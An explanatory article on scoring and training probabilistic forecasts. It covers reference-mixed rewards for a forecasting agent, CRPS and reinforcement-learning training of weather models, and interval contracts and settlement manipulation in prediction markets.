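The log score has a practical advantage for training on numbers, because changing a question's units doesn't change the differences between rewards. Switching from dollars to thousands of dollars changes squared errors and CRPS by a large factor, but it only adds a constant to the logarithm of a probability density. That constant is the same for every rollout, so subtracting the group's average reward removes it. Questions about ships and government debt can therefore use the same training settings without the harmful division by the standard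 deviation.

### Rewards mixed with a reference forecast

A worse forecast often scores better on a single outcome. In a demonstration with 250 simulated outcomes, Mantic compared a forecast that matched the true distribution with an overconfident one. The overconfident forecast got the better log score 60% of the time. But the correct forecast scored 1.16 nats (natural-log units) higher on average, which means it gave the outcome 3.2 times as much probability as a geometric average.

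The inflation example has the same pattern. Suppose an overconfident forecast gives 2% a probability of 0.56, 3% a probability of 0.43 and 6% only 0.01. It scores about 0.2 nats higher than the honest forecast when inflation is 2% or 3%, which happens 80% of the time, but 3 nats lower when inflation is 6%. On average, it scores 0.43 nats lower. If a model is trained on only a few such questions, they may include no months of high inflation, and the model may then learn to be overconfident.

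Mantic's solution combines the usual log score for the actual outcome with an expected log score, which is the average score the agent's forecast would get if outcomes followed a reference distribution. Mantic gets the reference distribution by running several frontier models on the same question with the same tools and combining their forecasts.

The table shows how this helps if the reference is correct and both scores count equally. Each entry is the overconfident forecast's reward minus the honest forecast's.

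| Inflation | Probability | Outcome only | Outcome and reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.45 | +0.22 | −0.10 |
| 3% | 0.35 | +0.21 | −0.11 |
| 6% | 0.20 | −3.00 | −1.71 |
| Average | | −0.43 | −0.43 |

The average difference is unchanged, but the honest forecast now scores better whatever happens. The reference penalizes the model every month for neglecting high inflation, whether or not inflation is high that month.

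Giving half the weight to a correct reference also halves the noise from the outcomes, so the trainer needs only a quarter as many questions to detect the same error. Distinguishing a forecast of 0.25 from the correct 0.20 would take about 250 yes/no questions instead of 1,000. The reference also limits the effect of wrong recorded answers to generated questions.

The risk is that the model copies the reference's mistakes. If the outcome has a weight of λ and the reference a weight of 1 − λ, the distribution with the best expected reward is

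λ × the true distribution + (1 − λ) × the reference.

Suppose the frontier models give 6% inflation a probability of 0.01 when the true probability is 0.20. With equal weights, the agent earns the highest expected reward by reporting 0.105. More training questions won't correct this, because the reward favours the wrong answer.

Only systematic mistakes have this effect. If the reference is too high on some questions and too low on similar ones, and the agent can't tell them apart, the errors cancel out over many questions. But frontier models are trained on much of the same text and, in this setup, use the same research tools, so they probably share some mistakes. In QuantSightBench, all 11 models gave ranges that were too narrow. Combining several forecasts helps because a mixture of distributions with different centres is wider than a typical forecast in it, but the mixture still leaves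 out any possibility missing from every forecast.

The same trade-off appeared when Levy trained a model on market prices instead of outcomes. Mantic's reward is safer because it still includes the outcome, which pulls the agent's forecasts back towards the truth when the reference is wrong. But the accuracy result in Thinking Machines Lab's post doesn't show how much the agent learned from outcomes and how much from the reference, because an agent that had only learned to imitate an ensemble of frontier models would also be about as accurate as a frontier model.

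Imitating the reference may be enough if the aim is cheaper forecasts. If the aim is to forecast better than the reference, a trainer could give it a high weight at first, while the agent's errors are large, and reduce the weight as the errors shrink. Eventually, the agent has to learn from the outcomes whatever the frontier models don't already know.

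## Weather models trained on single values and on distributions

Weather forecasting has the longest record of changing what large models are trained to predict. A learned weather model starts from the current state of the atmosphere and predicts temperature, wind, pressure and other quantities a few hours later at every point of a grid. It then repeats the step from its own forecast until it reaches the day of interest. Early models gave a single value for each quantity at each point. Many newer ones produce an ensemble, a set of possible futures that serves as a predictive distribution.

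### Half a storm in two places

Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on one of two grid cells, A or B, with equal probability, and leave the other dry. The model must output a single map, and the trainer sums the squared errors in the two cells.

| Map | Squared error if the storm hits A | Squared error if it hits B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm in A, none in B | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 5 mm in both | 50 | 50 | 50 |
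| No rain | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A storm may be equally likely to drop 10 mm of rain on either of two cells, but not both. The forecast that minimizes expected squared error is then the mean, 5 mm in each cell, even though the model can be certain that this won't happen.

A sharp map that puts the rain in the wrong place scores 200, twice as bad as a map with no rain. It gets 100 points for the rain it missed in B and 100 for the rain it wrongly put in A, which meteorologists call the double penalty. On average, a model that gets everything about the storm right except its location does no better here than one that misses the storm entirely.

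The blurring gets worse in forecasts further ahead, because the storm could be in more places. With ten equally likely cells, the best map under squared error shows 1 mm in each, so the forecast is for drizzle instead of a downpour. Absolute error doesn't solve the problem. With two cells, all three maps have the same average error, and with three or more equally likely cells, the best map shows no rain anywhere because the median in each cell is zero.

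*Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion* (Sener, Avati and colleagues, 2026) describes such blurring as hedging. Whether it is hedging depends on what the user asked for. The blurred map is a fair answer if the user wants the average rainfall to expect in each cell, but a poor one if they want to know what tomorrow's rain will look like.

### From single maps to ensembles

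Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) and the first version of AIFS, the learned model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), were both trained to minimize squared error. They beat physics-based models on many scores and gave useful warnings of many extreme events. But *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) shows that AIFS lost small-scale detail as it forecast further ahead, while the physics-based model kept it. Running several squared-error models side by side didn't produce a good distribution, because their forecasts were too similar.

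Their replacement, AIFS-CRPS, adds random noise inside the network, so each run gives a different forecast. During training, the model makes two or four forecasts from the same starting state, and the CRPS compares them with the recorded weather at each point. In the storm example, an ensemble with one map for each location has a CRPS of 2.5 per cell, or 5 in total, while each of the three single maps averages 10, so blurring no longer improves the model's score. The fair version of the CRPS can leave one forecast unconstrained when used on its own, so the team mixed in 5% of the plain CRPS.

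AIFS-CRPS improved on ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by 5–20% for most quantities above the surface, and its maps stayed sharp ten days ahead. Outside the tropics, its forecasts were too spread out for some quantities, which Lang and colleagues attribute mainly to starting conditions designed for the physics-based model. It also did worse in the stratosphere, where the training formula gave errors little weight.

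Google DeepMind followed GraphCast with GenCast, a diffusion model that builds each forecast by removing noise in many small steps, and then with FGN, which is trained on the CRPS at each location. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) compared GenCast and FGN on the weather of 2023. FGN had a better CRPS for 99.9% of the combinations of quantity, altitude and lead time, and its CRPS was 6.5% better on average. It predicted cyclone tracks three days ahead about as accurately as GenCast did two days ahead. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training formula, because FGN also combines four networks, each about three times the size of GenCast. However, a smaller version with a single network also beat GenCast on almost every measure.

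Training on the CRPS requires at least two complete forecasts per example, which takes a lot of compute for a diffusion model that runs its network 20 to 40 times per step. In *Swift*, Stock, Arcomano and Kotamarthi (2025) use a generative model that needs only one run per step, and fine-tune it on the CRPS of two forecasts over up to eight consecutive steps. The model is 39 times faster than comparable diffusion models and stays stable for 75 days.

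### Better distributions and better averages

The weather experiments show no trade-off between better distributions and accuracy in single numbers. The average of FGN's ensemble had a root-mean-square error 5.8% lower than GenCast's.

*Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test, comparing the same model before and after CRPS training. The model, WeatherCraft, turns each day's global weather into 37,800 tokens and learns to predict the next day's tokens, much as a language model predicts text. The team then fine-tuned it on the fair CRPS of two forecasts, first one day ahead and then two. They used a smooth approximation to the choice of tokens, which let them calculate directly how to change the model's probabilities, so this step wasn't reinforcement learning. The errors below are on a standardized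 scale, and lower is better.

| Model | Error of the ensemble average, day 5 | Day 15 | CRPS, day 5 | Day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before CRPS training | 0.372 | 0.597 | 0.153 | 0.248 |
| After CRPS training | 0.362 | 0.591 | 0.144 | 0.242 |

Both measures improved, even 13 days beyond the training range. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model, whose average forecasts became more accurate when they trained it on the CRPS.

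Li and colleagues also retrained nine models that give a single forecast, including GraphCast, on the same data. One day ahead, the best of them had about the same error as the average of eight WeatherCraft forecasts (0.144 and 0.145). By day 15, WeatherCraft's error was 17.6% lower than that of the best single-forecast model. A likely reason is that a single-forecast model uses each day's map as the input for the next, so it produces either one version of the weather or a blurred version that could never occur. An ensemble runs several realistic versions forward and averages them only at the end.

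### Good scores at every point, unrealistic maps

The CRPS at each location doesn't measure whether a model gets the relationship between locations right. Suppose an ensemble has two maps, one showing the storm in both cells and the other showing no rain. Each cell still has a 50% chance of 10 mm, so the total CRPS is 5, the same as for the correct ensemble. But this ensemble predicts a total rainfall of either 20 mm or nothing, when the total will certainly be 10 mm. A river authority that needs the total for the whole valley would get a badly wrong forecast from a model that scores as well as the correct one.

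*FourCastNet 3* (2025) makes the same point for ensembles of any size. It considers an ensemble drawn from the true distribution and shuffles its members separately at each location. The maps become nonsense, but the distribution at each location doesn't change, and neither does the CRPS.

Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025), in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model with proper score*, demonstrate the problem with waves. At any fixed point, waves of the same height with random starting positions have the same distribution of values whatever their wavelength, so the ordinary CRPS gave forecasts with the right and wrong wavelengths the same score. Their multi-scale loss splits each map into a smoothed version and the remaining fine detail, and applies the CRPS to both. A three-scale version identified the correct wavelength in the wave test. In AIFS-CRPS, a two-scale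 version made the maps more realistic and left the usual skill scores unchanged. ECMWF now uses this method in its operational AIFS ensemble.

Without such a term, a model can produce too much fine detail or too little. In that experiment, the model trained on the ordinary CRPS produced too much. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that CRPS-trained models tend to produce too little. These findings are compatible, because a score that does not measure how neighbouring points vary together does not reward the model for getting the amount of detail right. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) describes a regional model with points 2.5 km apart whose training adds a CRPS on the map's component waves for this reason.

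Another possible remedy is the energy score, which has the same form as the CRPS but uses the distance between whole maps. In the storm example, it gives the correct ensemble 3.5 and the faulty one 6.5 (lower is better), so it detects the error. It works less well on global maps. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models to scale-aware scoring* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026) compares otherwise identical models trained on the CRPS, on a global energy score, and on an energy score for each point and its neighbours. The three were about equally accurate outside the tropics. In the tropics, the neighbourhood version did best and the global version worst.

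The team then compared twelve training formulas by how much variation the resulting maps contained at each scale. The ordinary CRPS and the global energy score both controlled fine detail poorly, while every formula that treated scales separately did better. The weights on scales and quantities mattered at least as much as the type of score. The models were small, with grid points about 110 km apart, so the ranking may change at higher resolution.

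FGN is a partial exception. It trained only on the CRPS at each location, yet it beat GenCast by 8.7% on averages over whole regions, which depend on how locations vary together. Alet and colleagues point out that the CRPS doesn't guarantee this, since a separate model for each location could have a perfect CRPS and still produce unrealistic maps. They think the network's design explains the result. Each forecast step has 87 million output values, but all the random variation in them comes from 32 random numbers that affect the whole globe. The model can't vary each location independently, so the easiest way to get every location right is probably to learn which ones vary together. The constraint may also be slightly too tight, as some maps contain faint honeycomb patterns.

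### Rewards for storms and heatwaves

Forecast users often care about events, such as whether a heatwave will occur, and two studies from late 2026 use reinforcement learning to reward forecasts of such events directly.

Li and colleagues trained separate copies of WeatherCraft with GRPO on the critical success index, which is the number of hits (correctly forecast events) divided by the total number of hits, misses and false alarms. Each forecast is rewarded separately for its map of yes/no events. If the index is pooled over many storms like the one in the example, always choosing one cell scores 1/3, because half the forecasts are hits and the other half each produce a miss and a false alarm. Forecasting a full storm in both cells scores 1/2, so the index encourages that forecast, whereas squared error encourages forecasting half a storm in each cell.

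Predicting one more event generally raises the index if the event's probability is above S/(1 + S), where S is the current index. WeatherCraft started with an index of 0.177 for hot and cold spells on land, so it could raise it by predicting any spell with a probability above about 15%. It could also raise it by giving the same best map in every run, which would destroy the ensemble's spread. A penalty for moving away from the original model limits both effects.

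Training with a reward that favours overforecasting produced only small gains. It raised the land score to 0.182 and the marine heatwave score from 0.556 to 0.560, but in both cases the error of individual forecasts across all weather variables rose by about 1%.

Apple's rain model, FitzRoy, uses a better-designed reward. Sener and colleagues first trained a diffusion model to produce realistic rain maps for the continental United States, then used reinforcement learning to favour the maps that best matched what happened. Their reward has two parts:

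- The fractions skill score compares the share of cells above a rainfall threshold within 25 km neighbourhoods, so a storm slightly out of place loses little or nothing.
- The frequency bias is the number of forecast events divided by the number observed, and the reward favours values near 1.

If a single neighbourhood covers cells A and B, forecasting a sharp storm in either cell earns a perfect fractions skill score of 1. Forecasting half a storm in both cells scores 0.8 at a threshold of 2 mm and 0 at 8 mm. Forecasting a full storm in both scores 0.8 at either threshold and has a frequency bias of 2. The reward is therefore highest for forecasting one sharp storm, although storms displaced by much more than 25 km still incur the double penalty.

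Of the components the team tested, reinforcement learning improved accuracy the most, especially for heavy rain. Accuracy also improved at rainfall thresholds and neighbourhood sizes that the reward didn't include, and the maps stayed as realistic as before. For the Texas floods of July 2025, FitzRoy predicted extreme rain 19 hours ahead, while the leading physics-based model for the region underpredicted it even 6 hours ahead. The tests on eight weeks of held-out weather are stronger evidence than case studies like this one, which the team chose for their impact.

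FitzRoy gets its probabilities of rain from a separate part of the network, not from these rewarded maps. That part gives each location a distribution over 401 ranges of rainfall and is trained on the log score. This makes sense because rewarding the single best map trains the model to drop less likely possibilities, which an accurate distribution has to include. The team also tried training the underlying network to predict whether it would rain and how much, as a single amount instead of a distribution. The resulting maps were about as good, but only the distribution could give the probability of exceeding any chosen threshold.

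### Overconfidence in extreme weather

CRPS training hasn't fully solved overconfidence. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) checked temperature and rain forecasts for 2022–2024 from GenCast, NeuralGCM and the operational version of AIFS-CRPS. The forecast ranges were generally too narrow, and they missed the outcome most often when it was in the top 5% for the place and date.

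Part of that last result would appear even with perfect forecasts. A forecaster who knows only the long-run climate would correctly give a 90% range ending at the 95th percentile. That range would miss every day in the top 5%, although it would contain the outcome on 90% of all days. Selecting days by their outcome makes any forecaster look overconfident, so coverage over all days is the fairer test.

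Asch and colleagues correct the 90% ranges after each forecast, moving both ends of the next range outward by nine small steps after a miss and inward by one after a success. The width settles where one forecast in ten misses. In these tests, average coverage came within one percentage point of the 90% target within days, with almost no change in the CRPS. The method guarantees coverage only as a long-run average, not on extreme days.

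### From weather to world events

Training on squared error also blurs forecasts outside weather. If a central bank will cut interest rates by half a point at one of its next two meetings, and each meeting is equally likely, forecasting a quarter-point cut at each minimises expected squared error. A user who wants to see what could happen needs several complete paths, each with one half-point cut.

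Scoring each question separately, like scoring each location separately, also fails to test how a model relates the outcomes to each other. If a party has a 50% chance of winning each of two elections, its chance of winning both could be anything from 0 to 50%, and scores on the two separate questions can't show which figure the model would give. Adding the question "Will it win both?" tests this directly, much as scoring the total rainfall does for the two cells. Another approach, suggested by FGN's design, would be for a language model to describe one possible future per rollout and answer all the related questions within it.

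Weather models have much more data to learn from than models that forecast events such as elections and wars. Each weather situation also happens only once, so AIFS-CRPS learned from one outcome per forecast. It trained on 39 years of weather, or about 57,000 six-hour steps, which is close to the 45,000 questions that Mantic generated for its agent. But each step supplied outcomes for dozens of quantities at up to 542,080 points. Outcomes at neighbouring points are strongly correlated, but the same physics applies at every point and in every year. Elections and wars don't follow common rules in this way, so a model can learn much less about one from another.

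Weather models also learn more from each outcome, because the trainer can calculate how a small change in each forecast value would affect the CRPS. Group-relative training of a language model shows only which rollouts scored better, so it takes many comparisons to identify what made the difference.

The correction for narrow ranges needs frequent outcomes of the same kind. A weather station records one every day, but monthly inflation figures come out only twelve times a year, and about one in twelve should fall outside a 90% range even when the ranges are the right width. Finding the right width for inflation would therefore take years, and a question about a particular election has no next forecast to correct. A developer could pool many different questions, but the ranges might then be right on average but still too narrow for wars and too wide for inflation.

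## Experiments and live markets with interval contracts

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payment depends on a future outcome, and the price serves as a forecast. The contract's payout rule determines what the price indicates about traders' beliefs. Yes/no contracts are the most common, but traders can also bet on a number or a range of values.

### Three contracts, three summaries

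In *Prediction Markets*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) describe three basic types of contract. The table shows where each would trade if every trader held the beliefs in the inflation example (0.45 for 2%, 0.35 for 3% and 0.20 for 6%) and cared only about expected profit.

| Contract | Payment | Where trading settles | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment on an event | $1 if inflation is above 4% | $0.20 | Probability |
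| Payment proportional to a number | $1 for each percentage point of inflation | $3.15 | Mean |
| Bet on a cut-off | Double the stake if inflation is above the cut-off | 3% | Median |

In the third type, trading moves the cut-off instead of the price. At a cut-off of 2.5%, a bet on higher inflation wins with probability 0.55, so traders take that side and the cut-off rises. At 3.5%, that probability is 0.20, so traders bet on lower inflation and the cut-off falls.

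An interval contract belongs to the first type, because landing in a range is an event. A contract on 2–3% would trade at $0.80.

Small changes to the payment reveal other features of the distribution. A bet that costs $4 and returns $5 if inflation is above the cut-off breaks even when the chance of winning is 80%, so the cut-off settles at the 20% quantile. A contract that pays the square of inflation would trade at $12.15, and subtracting the square of the mean from that price gives the variance.

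### When the price isn't the average belief

Real traders disagree, so a price can be far from their average belief. The economist Charles Manski showed this in 2006 with a simple model in which every trader has the same budget and cares only about expected profit. At a price P, traders who think the event's probability is above P spend their whole budget on "yes" contracts and get 1/P of them per dollar. The others spend theirs on "no" contracts and get 1/(1 − P) per dollar. The numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts must be equal, so the share of traders buying "yes" must equal P.

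So a price of 0.20 means that 20% of the traders put the event's probability above 0.20, but it doesn't show how far above. If those traders are barely above 0.20 and everyone else is at zero, the average belief is about 0.04. If the 20% are certain of the event and everyone else is just below 0.20, the average is about 0.36. For a price P, the average belief can lie anywhere between P² and 2P − P².

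Manski's model is a worst case, since few people stake everything on a small edge. If traders instead have logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of their money is worth the same to them, they bet in proportion to their wealth and to the gap between their belief and the price. The price then equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. Manski's warning matters most for cheap contracts, and contracts on the extreme ranges of a distribution are usually cheap. In his model, a price of 0.05 is compatible with an average belief anywhere from 0.0025 to 0.0975.

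*Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) analysed more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, a US prediction market. Prices were informative and became more accurate towards closing, but cheap contracts won less often than their prices implied, a pattern known as favourite–longshot bias. A distribution built from such prices will probably put too much probability in its tails.

### A market on 365 opening days

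Othman and Sandholm ran the best-known test of interval contracts at Carnegie Mellon University and described it in *Automated market-making in the large* (2010). Traders bet on which day the new computer science buildings would open. The market had 365 possible outcomes, ten times as many as any earlier prediction market. Over almost a year, 169 active traders placed nearly 40,000 bets.

Othman and Sandholm (2013), in *The Gates Hillman prediction market*, explain why they wanted more than a single number. If half the traders in an inflation market expect a very low rate and half a very high one, the price of a proportional contract settles in the middle. That price may be an accurate mean, but it would mislead anyone who based policy on it.

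With 365 outcomes, a trader who wants to bet on a particular span of days may wait a long time for someone to take the other side. The market therefore used an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell at some price. A trader picked a start date and an end date, and the program quoted a price for the span. It used the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR, in which the price of day i is

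exp(sᵢ/b) / (the sum of exp(sⱼ/b) over all days j).

Here sᵢ is the number of contracts sold so far that pay $1 if the building opens on day i, and b is a constant that sets how much each trade moves the price. The prices always add up to 1. If a trader changes the price of the actual opening day from p to q and holds the contracts to the end, the profit is b × (ln q − ln p). The market therefore pays each trader for improving its log score. A trader with enough money who cared only about expected profit would do best by moving all 365 prices to match her own distribution.

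Othman and Sandholm found that the traders' prices were "spiky", with some days priced far above their neighbours. Spikes are cheap to create under the LMSR. Suppose b is $100 and all days start at the same price of 1/365. Buying 300 contracts on a single day costs about $5 and makes that day 20 times as expensive as the ones next to it. Doing the same for a 30-day span costs about $94. A trader can therefore create a spike with a few dollars, while a trader who thinks "some time in August" needs far more money to raise the whole month's prices as much relative to other days.

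Another flaw is that b stays fixed. The same $5 bet moves prices as far after 40,000 bets as on the first day, although by then the prices reflect much more information. The team later designed a market maker that adjusts to the amount of trading, and the University of Texas at Austin used a version of it to forecast when its computer science building would open.

The market forecast reasonably well. It reacted to official announcements about the building and anticipated some of them. Othman's thesis, *Automated Market Making* (2012), says it successfully predicted the opening date. But the building opened only once, so despite 40,000 bets there was only one outcome to score, which isn't enough to show whether the distribution was calibrated.

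Othman and Sandholm found that traders' reported confidence had little relation to how well they did. A few traders also placed a very large share of the bets, so the price was less of a group judgement than one would expect from the number of participants.

### Keeping interval prices consistent

The price of a contract on 2–4% inflation should equal the price of a contract on 2–3% plus the price of one on 3–4%. If each contract trades separately, nothing enforces this. Dudík, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities*, give the example of S&P 500 index options for December 2021, which had 56 strike prices. A trader could build about 1,500 intervals by combining four options at a time. But options at each strike price traded independently, so someone had to check them all to find and remove inconsistent prices.

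The LMSR avoids contradictory prices because it calculates every interval's price from one underlying distribution. One drawback is that the usual way of calculating a price adds up every value in the range, which is slow when the S&P 500 can land on any of 524,288 values in steps of one cent. Dudík and colleagues solve this with a tree. The top node covers the whole range, and each node splits its interval in two and stores a running total for the part below it. To find a price, the program follows a path down the tree and combines the totals it passes. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of intervals traders have used.

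The other drawback is that the market maker can lose money. An LMSR market maker that starts with equal prices can lose up to b × ln N, where N is the number of outcomes. This maximum loss is 5.9b for 365 days and 13.2b for 524,288 index values, and it grows as the steps get finer. Gao, Chen and Pennock proved in *Betting on the Real Line* (2009) that the loss has no limit for a continuous quantity. They also adapted a different mechanism, the dynamic parimutuel market, which keeps the loss bounded, but a trader can lose money even when the outcome lands inside the chosen interval.

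Dudík and colleagues instead run several LMSR markets in parallel, some with coarse intervals and some with fine ones. Each market has its own b, which is smaller for finer intervals. If the coarsest market splits the scale in two, and each later one doubles the number of intervals and halves b, the total loss stays below 2.8 times the coarsest market's b, however fine the intervals become.

Parallel markets can price the same event differently, so the market maker trades between them to remove the difference. Suppose the coarse market prices "above 4%" at 0.20, while the prices of the fine intervals above 4% add up to 0.26. The market maker buys in the coarse market and sells the same number of contracts in the fine one until the prices match. If both markets have the same b, they match at about 0.23. If one has a larger b, the common price is closer to that market's original price. In simulations,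 prices in the combined design converged quickly at both coarse and fine resolution, whichever kind of information the traders had.

### Inflation distributions from Kalshi

Kalshi lists separate yes/no contracts on whether monthly inflation will exceed 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4% and so on, and doesn't use one distribution to price them all. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) turns these prices into distributions by subtracting each contract's price from the price at the next lower threshold.

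Suppose the contracts for "above 0.2%", "above 0.3%" and "above 0.4%" trade at 0.70, 0.35 and 0.12. The implied probabilities are 0.30 for 0.2% or less, 0.35 for 0.2–0.3%, 0.23 for 0.3–0.4% and 0.12 for anything higher. If an old price makes the difference between two neighbouring contracts negative, Angelini sets that probability to zero and rescales the others to add up to 1.

Calculating the mean requires an extra assumption, because there are no prices for individual values within each range. Angelini places each range's probability at the midpoint of that range and puts the open-ended ranges close to the nearest threshold. In the example, placing the top range at 0.45% gives a mean of 0.27%, while placing it at 0.60% gives 0.28% with the same prices. The probability of inflation above 0.4% is 0.12 in both cases. Because a typical distribution has only four or five ranges, the threshold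 probabilities are its most reliable part.

The main sample has 282 distributions for headline consumer price inflation and 240 for core inflation, which leaves out food and energy. They were recorded between 30 days and one hour before each release. For headline inflation, the Kalshi mean had a root-mean-square error of 0.169 percentage points, compared with 0.331 for repeating the previous month's figure and 0.274 for a six-month average. For core inflation, it was only slightly better than such averages. These are easy benchmarks, and the distributions cover only 46 headline and 39 core releases.

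After an inflation figure 0.1 points above the consensus of professional forecasters polled by Reuters, the Kalshi market's probability that the next figure would exceed 0.3% was 4.7 percentage points higher, even after allowing for the new consensus. The gap between the market's mean and the consensus did not widen measurably. High tail probabilities also helped predict months of high inflation. In some of those months the market's mean stayed close to the consensus, so a contract that paid in proportion to inflation would not have given the same warning.

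### Forecasting a result and its size

Two research projects asked the same people for both a yes/no forecast and a number. Many Labs 2 repeated 28 psychology experiments, and 78 researchers traded contracts on whether each effect would appear again. They also forecast the size of each effect relative to the original. *Predicting replication outcomes in the Many Labs 2 study* (Forsell et al., 2019) reports that the yes/no markets predicted 75% of the 24 analysed outcomes correctly and had smaller errors than a survey of the same researchers. The survey did better on effect sizes. Its answers were significantly correlated with the results, while the effect-size markets attracted little trading and did poorly.

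The reversal may have more to do with trading than with numbers. A survey gets an answer from every participant on every question, but a market depends on people choosing to trade.

The second project, part of a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested new hypotheses about how groups innovate. Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes in the Defense Advanced Research…*, recruited 39 researchers to bet on 22 hypotheses. Each trader had $25 for yes/no contracts and $25 for contracts on effect sizes. A yes/no contract paid 100 points if the effect went in the predicted direction and the data were at least ten times more likely under the hypothesis than without it.

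The effect-size contract paid

50 × (X + 1) points,

where X is the difference between two groups in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). It paid nothing for an effect of −1, 50 points for no effect and 100 points for an effect of 1. The payment is proportional to the effect, so the price reveals a mean. The average forecast of 0.17 corresponds to a price of 58.5.

The same researchers also filled in a survey before trading. It scored the answers to both questions by squared error, which rewards reporting the probability and the mean.

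Neither method worked. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.31 for the yes/no markets, 0.26 for the effect-size markets, 0.14 for the yes/no survey and 0.06 for the effect-size survey. None was statistically significant. Comparing the published forecasts with constant ones makes the failure clearer:

| Forecast | Average Brier score, yes/no | Median absolute error, effect size |
|---|---|---|
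| Market | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Survey | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Constant (50% or zero effect) | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The data supported only six of the 22 hypotheses, while the market's average probability was 0.58. Traders in earlier markets on replications had an advantage because they could see how strong the original evidence was, which isn't possible with new hypotheses.

Another problem was that the effect-size contract could pay only on a limited range of effects, and three of the observed effects (−1.40, 1.46 and 2.57) fell outside it. Even a trader who knew these results in advance could not have made the price reflect them. Most of the other effects were close to zero, so the contract failed in the cases where a number would have added most to a yes/no answer.

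Prices in the two sets of markets were also inconsistent with each other. For one hypothesis, the final effect-size price implied a large effect of 0.80, while the yes/no price implied only a 43% chance that the hypothesis would be supported. The actual effect was 0.00. The contracts were on separate platforms with separate budgets, and no market maker traded between them. Averaging prices over the second half of the trading period raised the yes/no correlation to 0.48 but lowered the effect-size correlation to almost zero, so the weak correlation for the final effect-size prices may have been luck.

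### Interval reports and risk aversion in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can pay people directly for a report, which removes the problem of thin trading. In *Eliciting interval beliefs*, Peeters and Wolk (2017) asked participants to give a range for when a randomly generated series would end. The payment favoured narrow ranges that contained the outcome. Participants did not know how the computer generated the series but could learn from experience. They learned to place their ranges almost optimally when volatility was low, but when it was high they learned only where to centre the range, not how wide to make it.

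One possible reason is that feedback about location is easier to use than feedback about width. A forecaster who sees an outcome above the range has reason to move the range up, but learns little about width from an outcome inside it, because a range that is far too wide would also contain that outcome. Finding the right width takes many small corrections, like those Asch and colleagues apply to weather forecasts, and few people would think of making them.

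Another difficulty is that people dislike risk. A scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy for someone who wants the highest expected payment, but a risk-averse person will accept a lower expected payment to reduce their risk.

Suppose a participant earns $100 × (1 − the Brier score) for the question "above 4%?" and believes the probability is 0.20. An honest report of 0.20 pays $96 if the answer is no and $36 if it is yes, while a report of 0.50 pays $75 either way. A participant whose satisfaction rises with the square root of the payment does best by reporting about 0.26.

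To find the best report for a full distribution scored with the multi-option Brier score, the participant multiplies the probability of each outcome by the value of an extra dollar if that outcome occurs, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The payment is lower after an unlikely outcome, so an extra dollar is worth more, and the report is therefore flatter than the belief. In the inflation example, with the same square-root preferences and maximum payment, the probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 become 0.43, 0.35 and 0.22.

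The probability of inflation above 4% therefore rises to 0.26 in the yes/no report but only to 0.22 in the distribution. Spreading probability over several outcomes brings their payments closer together, so there is less risk to avoid. The distortion shrinks further with many narrow ranges.

Harrison and colleagues (2017) proved general results of this kind in *Scoring rules for subjective probability distributions* and tested them in the laboratory. They concluded that, at realistic levels of risk aversion, experimenters can recover the main features of a person's distribution without correcting for risk aversion. The correction is harder to avoid for yes/no reports. Experimenters can instead pay participants with a chance of winning a fixed prize rather than an amount of money. In theory, risk aversion then doesn't affect the best report, because everyone wants the highest chance of winning.

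### Moving the outcome across the line

Experiments on market manipulation have mostly been reassuring. In laboratory markets run by Hanson, Oprea and Porter in 2006, some traders had a reason to push the price in one direction, but the others expected this and prices stayed accurate. Those manipulators could change only the forecast, whereas traders on some live markets can also change the outcome.

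The clearest evidence comes from Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, launched on February 12, 2026, which pays $1 if Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) compares trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the launch. Net buying or selling in the last ten seconds before each contract settled rose by about 50%. This increase was 3.9 times as large in the 6% of windows where traders considered the two outcomes almost equally likely just before the close. In those windows, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas a movement caused by real news would have lasted longer.

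This fits the theory that a yes/no target makes tampering most tempting in close cases. Raising the price of Bitcoin by 0.02% adds only 0.02% to the value of a contract that pays in proportion to that price, but it can double the value of a yes/no contract bought for 50 cents.

Dai and colleagues classified the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. A side that the market had given at least a 90% chance of winning lost 1% of the time in normal windows and 34% of the time when a late push went against it. Large orders move prices whatever their purpose, so this figure alone doesn't prove manipulation. The reversals and the concentration in close windows are better evidence. Hedging is an unlikely explanation, because a trader with a nearly decided contract has almost nothing left to hedge.

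Dai and colleagues identified 821 of about 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators. These accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and broke even in the others, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated windows. The researchers selected the accounts by their profits and did not observe the holders' intentions, so some may just have been lucky.

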